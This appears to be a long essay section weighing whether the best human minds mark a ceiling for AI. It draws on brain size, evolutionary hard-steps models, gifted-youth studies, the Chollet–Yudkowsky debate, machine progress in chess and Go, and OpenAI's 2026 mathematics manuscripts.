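His third explanation is that the human range really is enormous. A mouse might score 10 on a scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, so that most of the distance from mouse to Einstein lies within our own species. He uses brain size as a weak check. In one sample of 46 men it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains is 450, not much less than the 550 between the smallest human brain and the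 largest chimpanzee's. A measure that adjusts brain size for body size gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured by difference (5 against 2), but smaller if measured by ratio (3 against 5), so this measure can't settle the matter.

Alexander is rightly tentative about all this, since brain size predicts intelligence poorly. But his third explanation weakens the hope that machines will stop near our level. If evolution produced such an enormous range in a few million years, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

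### What limits a brain and what limits a computer

We can also ask directly what kept human brains from getting better, and whether the same things would limit a computer. The figures in this table are approximate.

| Constraint | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.3 litres | A building or several |
| Power | 20 watts | Up to a gigawatt |
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres a second | Up to about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
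| Working life | Decades, after a long childhood | No fixed limit, since its contents can move to new hardware |
| Passing on knowledge | Each child learns from scratch | Exact copying |

A gigawatt would power about 50 million brains. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres in the time a fast nerve signal takes to cross one brain, so a machine could fill a city without its signals taking longer to cross it than ours take to cross a brain.

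The limits on brains come partly from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that greater intelligence can require more energy and a slower childhood. In a dangerous environment, an animal may also die before it benefits from its extra ability to learn. Natural selection favours more intelligence only while it leads to more surviving offspring, which can stop happening long before brains are as good as they could be. None of these drawbacks applies to a machine in the same form. A machine needs electricity, but its owners can choose to buy a great deal of it.

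*Less is More*, a 2025 preprint, treats the limits more favourably, arguing that scarce energy and a short life led individuals to improve their cognitive abilities. That may be right about our ancestors, since an animal with unlimited food and time would have little need to think efficiently. But it is a weak reason to expect less of machines, because computing power costs money and developers already have a strong incentive not to waste it.

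Machines can also grow much faster than brains. According to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, OpenAI's language models became about a thousand times larger in four years. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. Human brains took some six million years to become three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They warn that each rate is uncertain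 and that the trend may not last.

However, more computing power is not the same as more intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) adapts an example from the novelist Vernor Vinge of a dog that thinks faster, which would still be unlikely to play chess. The table shows that computers have more room than brains, but not that anybody knows how to use it.

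*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes several limits that people often confuse. Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner would not know everything. There is also a limit to what a mind can do with a given amount of resources, and there are limits to each kind of hardware, such as silicon chips, and each kind of algorithm, such as neural networks. Von Neumann's abilities are evidence about one kind of hardware running one kind of algorithm on 20 watts, but they don't show where the other limits lie. The same reasoning should worry optimists about AI, because today's chips and neural networks may also reach their limits well below the best that is possible.

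### The step from chimpanzee to human

A zoologist who studied only chimpanzees could use the von Neumann inference to conclude that, because no chimpanzee has ever built a rocket, nothing descended from a similar ape will walk on the Moon. MIRI asks why this reasoning fails for chimpanzees if it works for us. I don't think Chollet has a good answer unless he can show that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are close to a limit that applies to every kind of mind.

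The step may also have involved a fairly small change in design. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* notes that both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that we have no extra module for engineering. Some of the wiring differs, and our prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main visible difference is size. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect a threshold effect, as in a lump of uranium, where a little more material turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. They admit nobody knows what the threshold was for our ancestors, or whether machines face a similar one.

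Some writers go further and treat our evolution as evidence that engineers will succeed in building intelligent machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight, because birds and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers argues that if a blind process like evolution could produce human intelligence, we can probably produce it too.

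Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution shows human-level intelligence to be possible, but they warn against inferring that it evolved easily. Even if intelligence evolved on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, it would still evolve somewhere in a large enough universe, and everyone who wondered about its origins would live on a planet where it had. We would therefore find that intelligence had evolved on our planet however unlikely that was. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories produce anyone to observe them.

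#### What the bias can't hide

This objection doesn't apply to all the evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, as did crows. Our existence required our own ancestors to become intelligent, but not octopuses, so getting from a primitive nervous system to an octopus's level of intelligence was probably not extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never be extended to human level, just as a chess program can't easily be adapted to other problems.

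The timing of our evolution provides another clue. In a model by the physicist Brandon Carter, our evolution required several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen before the Earth became uninhabitable. The economist Robin Hanson explained the model with the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Two are easy, and the other three would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar almost always fails, but in the rare successes, each hard lock takes about the same amount of time, and about that much time is left at the end.

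In the simplest version, the chance that all n hard steps are complete by time t, given that they are complete by the deadline T, is

(t/T)ⁿ

The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce us and has roughly 1.1 billion left, so t/T is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, only about 21 percent of successful planets would have finished as early as ours did, and with twenty, about 1 percent. So there were probably few hard steps, and they should be spread fairly evenly over those 4.5 billion years. The last step to us may have been a hard one. But if there were seven hard steps in all, the chance that another fell within the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' is less than 1 percent. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that at most one hard step has happened since the split.

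Biologists and Earth scientists have recently questioned the hard-steps model itself. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, surveyed eight published lists of hard steps and found the origin of *Homo sapiens* on every one. They propose that there may have been no hard steps. The Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex life for most of its history, so we may have evolved late because suitable conditions arose late. They don't claim to have refuted the model, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* still presents it as attractive, partly because it would explain why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere.

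If Mills and colleagues are right, the step from ape to human was probably not a freak event, and modest changes to a brain can bring very large gains. If it was a freak event, we can learn little from it about how easily engineers could produce gains of that size. Either way, the abilities of the best chimpanzee were not a limit for humans, and observer selection doesn't change that.

### The case for doubt

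Walsh believes that intelligence may have limits besides the obvious physical ones, simply because it is complex. He gives the example of Dunbar's number. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger social groups, and this relation suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that we are close to a limit on intelligence, but also little reason to think that such a limit must be far above us.

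Walsh is right that nobody knows where the limit lies. But if it could be almost anywhere above us, it would be a coincidence for it to lie just beyond the best human. That would need an explanation, for example that evolution had already pushed brains close to the limit for every kind of mind. Human brains need a lot of food and a long childhood, which suggests that evolution stopped for these reasons instead. Walsh also thinks that the limits for electronic machines are likely to be much higher than those for brains.

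Walsh also argues from diminishing returns. If each improvement to a machine is half as large as the last, it can keep improving forever without doubling its intelligence. Some problems also become harder much faster than computers improve. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. These are good arguments against intelligence that grows without limit, which is the idea Walsh is mainly disputing. They are weaker against a machine far more intelligent than the best humans, because people face the same hard problems with slower brains. In 2016 Walsh himself expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years.

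In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, Hsu objects that we underestimate how hard it is to make an intelligent being because we see them everywhere. He compares us to islanders who find aluminium propellers in Second World War wreckage and imagine they could manufacture their own. Evolution found the design for a human brain through a gigantic search, with trillions of creatures over billions of years, and we had little idea how to find the few programs that would behave intelligently.

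Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution's search for intelligence, by simulating the nervous systems of all animals over a billion years, would require a computer to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to finish within a year. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶, and another century of progress at the usual rate would barely have reached the bottom of the range. A deliberate search could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

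This is a strong argument against repeating evolution, but engineers have not had to repeat it. They train neural networks on what people have already written, and have reproduced some parts of human intelligence this way. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system produced in a single batch. Hsu's warning still applies to superintelligence, though, because there is no existing example of it to copy.

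Hsu also suggests that human limits might restrict machines indirectly, through the people who build them. He accepts that a researcher might stumble on a design that works better than she can understand, but he finds it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper comprehension. Yet developers have improved neural networks for years while understanding little of what goes on inside them, mostly by making them larger and training them on more data. Natural selection, which involves no comprehension at all, also turned an ape's brain into one that could do physics.

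## What exceptionally intelligent people achieve

Most people with extremely high IQs have never solved a famous problem, and none of them rules the world. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay from 2017, Chollet treats this as evidence about machines. MIRI quotes the essay at length in its reply. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A brain achieves nothing by itself. It needs a body, an upbringing and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak.
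2. If brainpower were still what mattered most, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world.
3. They don't, although by Chollet's count tens of thousands of them are alive.
4. So our surroundings hold us back, not our brains.
5. A machine with a superhuman brain would have the same surroundings, so it would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

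The observation about high-IQ people mainly supports the conclusion that a superintelligent machine would achieve less than people hope or fear. Mind Matters put a different conclusion in its headline, that such a machine is unlikely to exist. The observation can't show that exceptional minds don't occur, because it is about people who have them. Chollet himself writes that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one human, but he denies that such a brain could then design a better one by itself.

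The two conclusions are still connected. If clever machines achieve little, they will do little to speed up AI research, and superintelligence will arrive later. Bottlenecks could also keep a machine below the threshold in some fields. It might have to wait for the same clinical trials as everyone else in medicine, for example, though it could outdo everyone in mathematics by proving theorems nobody else can, however little power it had.

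### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Psychologists have been collecting evidence on step 3 for half a century. In 1968 Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, met a bored 12-year-old named Joseph Bates who was teaching a programming language to graduate students. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) describes how Stanley gave Bates the SAT, an American college admissions exam for 16- to 18-year-olds. Bates did so well that Stanley persuaded a dean to admit him at 13.

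Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to find more such children and follow them through life. The method appears in Lubinski and Benbow (2006), *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, by the psychologists who took over the study. Children who came in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test could take the SAT at about 12 or 13. The study has followed more than 5,000 people, including these three groups:

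| Years chosen | People | Selection by SAT score | Doctorate by age 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 2,188 | Top 1 in 100 | About 25% |
| 1976–1979 | 778 | Top 1 in 200 | Over 30% |
| 1980–1983 | 501 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Over 50% |

(The last percentage covers only those who scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics.)

Clynes reports that the top 1 percent earn advanced degrees at about 25 times the normal rate, and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 50 times. Those multiples assume that 1 percent of American adults have a doctorate. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a later review, gives the figure as "under 2%", which could halve both multiples but would not change the comparison between the two groups.

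The groups also grew up at slightly different times, so Lubinski, Benbow and their colleague Jonathan Wai divided each of the first two groups into quarters by mathematics score and compared the top and bottom quarters. The bottom quarter averaged 455 and the top quarter 620. More than 20 years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, more patents, higher incomes and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities. By the end of high school, the SAT could hardly have distinguished these quarters, because both were close to its maximum. Studies that test people at the usual age can therefore miss a real difference.

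#### Hsu's figures

Stephen Hsu gives more dramatic numbers in Nautilus. He writes that the top fifth of the group were six times as likely as the bottom fifth to have a patent, 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and almost eight times as likely to have tenure in a STEM field at a top-50 university.

These numbers appear to come from a chart in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Ferriman Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010). The chart compares quarters, as Hsu's own preprint correctly says, not fifths. Its ratios compare odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 2 percent of the bottom quarter earned a STEM doctorate, an odds ratio of 18 would mean that about 27 percent of the top quarter did, making them about 13 times as likely to earn one, not 18. For something as rare as tenure at a leading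 university, the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are almost the same.

Hsu also places the whole top group at the 1-in-10,000 level or above, which looks too high. The top quarter of the top 1 percent is the top 1 in 400, and its average of 620 in the earlier comparison is well below the 700 that marks 1 in 10,000. These corrections make the effect smaller, but the top quarter still did much better.

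#### Ability or opportunity

The later success of the study's most able members may be partly due to accelerated schooling. In one of the study's papers on them, 95 percent had skipped grades or accelerated their education in some other way. A reader's comment on *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, by Stewart-Williams, attributes this objection to the writer Erik Hoel.

Hoel has a point, since Clynes reports that children who skipped a grade were 60 percent more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than equally able children who didn't. But schooling doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared 1,586 people from the top 1 percent with others who had the same level of degree. Those with higher childhood scores were still more likely to have a patent or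 a scientific publication.

### Where the advantage levels off

Lubinski and Benbow reject the popular theory that extra intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120, and their data contradict it as a general rule. But some outcomes do level off. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later pay. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

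This is good evidence that extreme incomes don't require extreme intelligence. It is weaker evidence about people with extreme intelligence, because the Swedish army's scale had a low ceiling. Income is also a poor measure of scientific achievement.

The American study also shows a hint of levelling off. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1 percent of the two less selective groups, from the top 1 in 100, had tenure at a major research university four decades after the test. Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review gives comparable figures for two samples from the top 1 in 10,000, with 7.5 percent in their own study and 4.3 percent in a similar programme at Duke University. Both rates are less than double that of the top 1 in 100, although the abler groups had had less time to get tenure.

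Most of the ablest children became successful professionals but achieved little beyond that. In the study's own 1-in-10,000 sample, 44 percent earned a doctorate and 15 percent a patent. One person in the two samples held 43 patents, and another played poker for a living. One exception is Terence Tao, who attended a programme that Stanley started for gifted children and won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, at 31. But being a prodigy is mainly evidence that someone learns fast, and adult achievement depends on many other things. Lubinski and Benbow say that children at the 1-in-200 level can learn a full high-school course in three weeks, and that those at the 1-in-10,000 level can learn at least twice as much in that time.

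#### Why most famous people have merely high scores

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began a study of Californian children with high IQs. He rejected William Shockley, who had an IQ of 129, and Luis Alvarez. Both later won Nobel Prizes in physics, while only a few of the children Terman chose became eminent scientists. People often tell this story to show that very high intelligence doesn't matter, but it would prove little even if both boys were only moderately gifted. Terman's test was also highly verbal, so it may have missed two boys who were exceptional at mathematics.

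Suppose 100 million people have high scores and 100,000 have extreme scores. If 1 in 100,000 of the high scorers becomes famous for an intellectual achievement, they produce 1,000 famous people. If extreme scorers are 20 times as likely to become famous, 1 in 5,000 of them does, which adds 20 more. Extreme scorers then make up about 2 percent of the famous people. They would have to be 1,000 times as likely to become famous to make up half.

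The same thing happens with doctorates. In a population of a million Americans, 10,000 are in the top 1 percent, and 25 percent of them, or 2,500 people, earn doctorates. Only 100 are in the top 1 in 10,000, and 50 percent of them, or 50 people, earn doctorates.

Extreme scorers may supply a larger share of great scientists. Hsu describes a 1952 book by the psychologist Anne Roe, who gave a difficult test to 64 eminent scientists, including Luis Alvarez, whom Terman had turned down. Their median scores on both the verbal and mathematical parts were about four SDs above average, beyond the 1-in-10,000 level. Taken literally, this would make someone at that level about 5,000 times as likely as the average person to become an eminent scientist. That estimate is risky to rely on because Roe tested few people, most of them in their forties after decades of practice at such thinking, and because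 scores that high are hard to calibrate.

Very intelligent people achieve more than others, and even within the top 1 percent, the more intelligent achieve more. Chollet's factual premise is therefore partly wrong, but he is right that nobody's power has grown in proportion to their IQ.

### Von Neumann's power and a much larger mind

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Chollet's claim about outstanding problems by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, who all solved problems that had defeated very able people. According to Hsu, the physicist Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann was faster than Fermi by as much as Fermi was faster than the student.

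The physicist Lev Landau rated theorists on a scale where each step up meant a tenfold drop in impact. Nautilus reports that he put Einstein at 0.5, Bohr and Dirac at 1, and himself, late in life, at 2. By his ratings, Einstein had about three times Bohr's impact and thirty times Landau's. The ratings are only one man's opinion, but they suggest that small differences between brains can have large effects.

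These people also depended on their surroundings. Einstein used a geometry of curved space that mathematicians had developed in the previous century. Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton, so conditions in Europe at the time probably favored its invention. None of the three could have done the same work in the Stone Age, and none came close to controlling the world.

Yudkowsky's main reply, in MIRI's article, is that this is little evidence about what a much more powerful mind could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and by the recombination argument it had no complex new machinery. Yudkowsky imagines a machine with a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's that thinks a million times faster and surpasses every human talent. Even if such a machine could do enormous things, the human von Neumann might still be no more impressive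 than he was.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that exceptionally intelligent people would achieve no more than they have if superintelligence would achieve little, and an 80 percent chance if it would achieve a great deal. Someone who initially thought "little" was 50 percent likely should then raise that only to 53 percent. These figures are invented, but Chollet needs the 80 percent figure to be much lower. It would be lower if power rose steadily with intelligence from the average person upwards, without speeding up. A supporter of Chollet could reasonably expect that, since nobody has seen what happens beyond the human range.

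The reply also applies to people who are confident about superintelligence. If the best humans are too similar to the rest of us to show that a much larger mind would be weak, they can't show that it would be powerful either. Citing von Neumann as a preview of what a machine will do therefore has the same problem as Chollet's argument.

### What thinking faster can't speed up

Chollet's best remaining point is that much of what we want to know requires experiments, data or other people's cooperation, and all of these take time. If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting that no amount of thought can shorten, and the thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

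1/(w + (1 − w)/k)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and half of that is spent on trials in patients. Thinking 1,000 times faster would only cut the total to about five years. If trials took up a fifth of the time, the project would go five times faster, and if they took up 2 percent, it would go 48 times faster.

Yudkowsky accepts that there would be such a loss. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up only 50 times. By the formula, this implies that waiting would take up about 2 percent of the work. His guess may be too optimistic for research that depends on long training runs, though he expects the researchers to switch to smaller experiments. If the computers were 1,000 times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he guesses that progress would speed up at most 5 times.

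The formula treats intelligence as speed, which probably understates what a superintelligence could do. A better scientist also chooses better experiments and learns more from each one. A machine could run many experiments at once and read far more than any person. But it can't infer facts that the available data don't contain.

In 2017 Yudkowsky listed protein folding among the problems a superhuman AI might solve. Three years later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of most proteins it was tested on, which biologists had been trying to do for fifty years. It could do this only because it had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out one at a time over decades.

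The need for cooperation also limits what intelligence can achieve. A machine that designs a better power station still needs permission, money and builders. A single mind can do purely intellectual work without much cooperation. Yudkowsky mentions an online chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves with the help of four chess masters. People exchange ideas slowly through speech and text, so a thousand brains don't think like one brain a thousand times the size.

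This makes the second conclusion more plausible in some fields than in others. Bottlenecks hardly affect mathematics but could greatly slow medicine. They give little reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine could exist.

### Diminishing returns

Chollet also argues that science advances at a steady pace even though the number of scientists keeps growing. He thinks physics progressed no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially. This is a good answer to Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, but it is a weak one here because a larger population and more machines explain much of that growth.

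The philosopher David Thorstad develops the point about research more carefully in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the idea that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than humans. He argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom have calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that even exponential growth in computing power may bring only linear growth in intelligence. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added roughly the same number of rating points.

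One reply is that the chess result depends on the scale used to measure skill. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Another reply is that Bloom's figures measure the effect of hiring more people of ordinary ability, not of adding one researcher far better than any of them. The Kasparov match suggests that these effects are very different. Exact copies of a machine would also not need the years of training that every new scientist needs.

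These replies weaken the argument without refuting it. An intelligence explosion could still stop if ideas became harder to find faster than machines got better at finding them. But that argument is about how fast machines would improve, and human engineers could also build a superintelligent machine through slow progress.

Chollet has since softened his position a little. His essay's title originally said "impossibility", but the Lifeboat Foundation's repost is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In 2017 he wrote that there was no such thing as general intelligence, but in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he proposed measuring how general a system's intelligence is by how efficiently it learns unfamiliar tasks. Neither change affects his argument from people with high IQs.

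## How machines have passed the human range

In chess and Go, machines reached the level of the best human players and kept improving. In mathematics, general-purpose models took about fifteen months to go from the level of gifted teenagers to producing claimed solutions to famous open problems. A starting probability based only on the number of years since 1956 doesn't account for this progress.

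A superintelligent machine would have to far surpass the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Games are good evidence of how far a machine has surpassed people, because ratings show where the best human stands, but they are poor evidence of breadth, since a chess engine can only play chess.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts (2020) worked out how long machines took to cross the human range in several fields. The table also includes draughts, which comes from the project's older page on human intelligence.

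| Field | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above every human rating, 2006 | About 50 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2019 | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

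The times are not directly comparable, because only chess and Go run from a beginner to beyond the best person.

The start date is the weak point in the chess estimate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 1957 because a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec rates a program from that year at about 800, a beginner's level. Moravec doesn't seem to have given a source. Another unsourced chart rates a machine above 1,000 in about 1950.

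The end date is firmer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show that a machine is the stronger player. AI Impacts puts the end date at 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and the highest human rating was 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list and puts the crossing in 2005, with the program Shredder 9.

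*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, because Go programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The first program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners. The end date comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in all three games of a match in May 2017. Three wins are not much evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player, since a player of equal strength would win all three games one time in eight. But in October DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win even 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should beat him more than half the time.

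StarCraft is a strategy game in which players run both an economy and an army. It came out in 1998 with built-in computer opponents. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the sequel, above 99.8 percent of ranked players. That is professional level, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than the best human.

The three years for image classification cover a much narrower range of skill. The usual standard for a trained person on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, comes mainly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy. He practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more with five guesses each, and got 5.1 percent wrong. A colleague who had practised less got 12 percent wrong. The winning program of 2012 got about 15 percent wrong, and by 2015 several programs were below 5 percent. Many of the categories are dog breeds, so an untrained person does badly mostly because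 they don't know the breeds.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, adds that machines took about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon. She concludes that if narrow programs cross the human range slowly, a general machine would probably also need some time to get from barely employable to as good as an AI researcher. The tasks that took machines years instead of decades were mostly easy or narrow, such as arithmetic.

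### The best human was no barrier

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which converts the gap between two ratings into an expected result. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or 99 percent. By July 2020 the best engine on the Swedish list was rated 3558, 676 points above the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. That gap gives the engine an expected score of 98 percent, and the best engines have improved since.

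The exact lead is uncertain because engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines. But a lead of this size is about a third of the rating gap between a beginner and Carlsen, and engines built it in only 14 years.

If the best human had been near a natural limit, progress should have slowed sharply as programs approached it. The Swedish list began in 1984 with a program rated 1631, and the best rating rose by about 58 points a year from then until Rybka in 2006. Over the next 14 years, when programs were already better than any human, it rose by about 47 points a year. Progress slowed modestly, with no sharp change around 2850.

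Go gives even stronger evidence. AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version of AlphaGo, learned without any human games. It started with only the rules and random moves, and improved by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 40 days it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had just beaten Ke Jie, the best player in the world. By the Elo formula, an 89 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 360 points.

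Researchers needed about half a century to find the right method for Go, but AlphaGo Zero then went from random play to beyond the best human in days, in a single training run. The histories in the table measure the researchers' progress, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly a machine would cross the human range once somebody had found a good method for general intelligence.

Draughts is the exception. AI Impacts notes that the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994, and that researchers proved in 2007 that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. No machine can therefore do better than draw against perfect play. The human champion Marion Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in about 40 years, so he was already close to perfect play.

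How far a machine can get ahead of us depends on the task. Draughts is a small game, so there is little room to surpass the best human players. Science and mathematics seem to offer more room, as chess and Go do, because even the best people leave most of the hard problems unsolved.

Self-play needs exact rules and a clear winner, which most intellectual work lacks. A chatbot first learns to imitate human writing, which by itself might leave it near the level of the people it imitates. Developers now also train chatbots on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training rewards a correct solution even if no one has written it down before.

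### Mathematics

Mathematics is a better test than games of whether machines can pass the human range. Mathematical ability can go far beyond that of the best mathematicians, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. The machines are also general-purpose language models, which can do more than mathematics.

#### The olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives talented school students six problems, worth 42 points in total. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers, so its score was a company claim, although it published the proofs for others to check.

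Both models failed the sixth problem, and a few teenagers got full marks, so machines were still inside the human range on this test. Olympiad problems are also far easier than research, because someone already knows the answer and a good student can find it in an hour or two.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about open research problems, nearly all produced by a model it has not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as a broad range of new results. They fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI turned to open problems after its models scored too high on its existing mathematics benchmarks for the tests to be useful. An average result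 took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed solutions to very famous problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed any of these when the manuscripts came out, and checking a major proof can take years.

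OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released a day earlier. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

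The known error rate is 17 manuscripts out of 722, or 2.4 percent, but the true rate could be much higher because experts have read only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

Formal verification means translating a proof into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version in November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in the proofs without a Lean version.

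Lean is very good at catching sign errors, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. If the translation into Lean leaves out a condition, Lean may certify a proof of something much easier. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* makes the similar point that independent mathematicians still have to judge a result's assumptions and importance.

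#### What counts as beating the mathematicians

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. If each family stands for one problem, the company published results on about 9 percent of them. This is only a rough success rate, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show the model's limits much more clearly.

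The word "open" can also mislead. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. The search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the 2026 manuscripts were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If nobody had tried to solve a problem before, solving it doesn't show that a machine is better than the specialists. Solving a few famous problems is therefore better evidence than solving hundreds of obscure ones, since many able people have tried the famous ones and failed.

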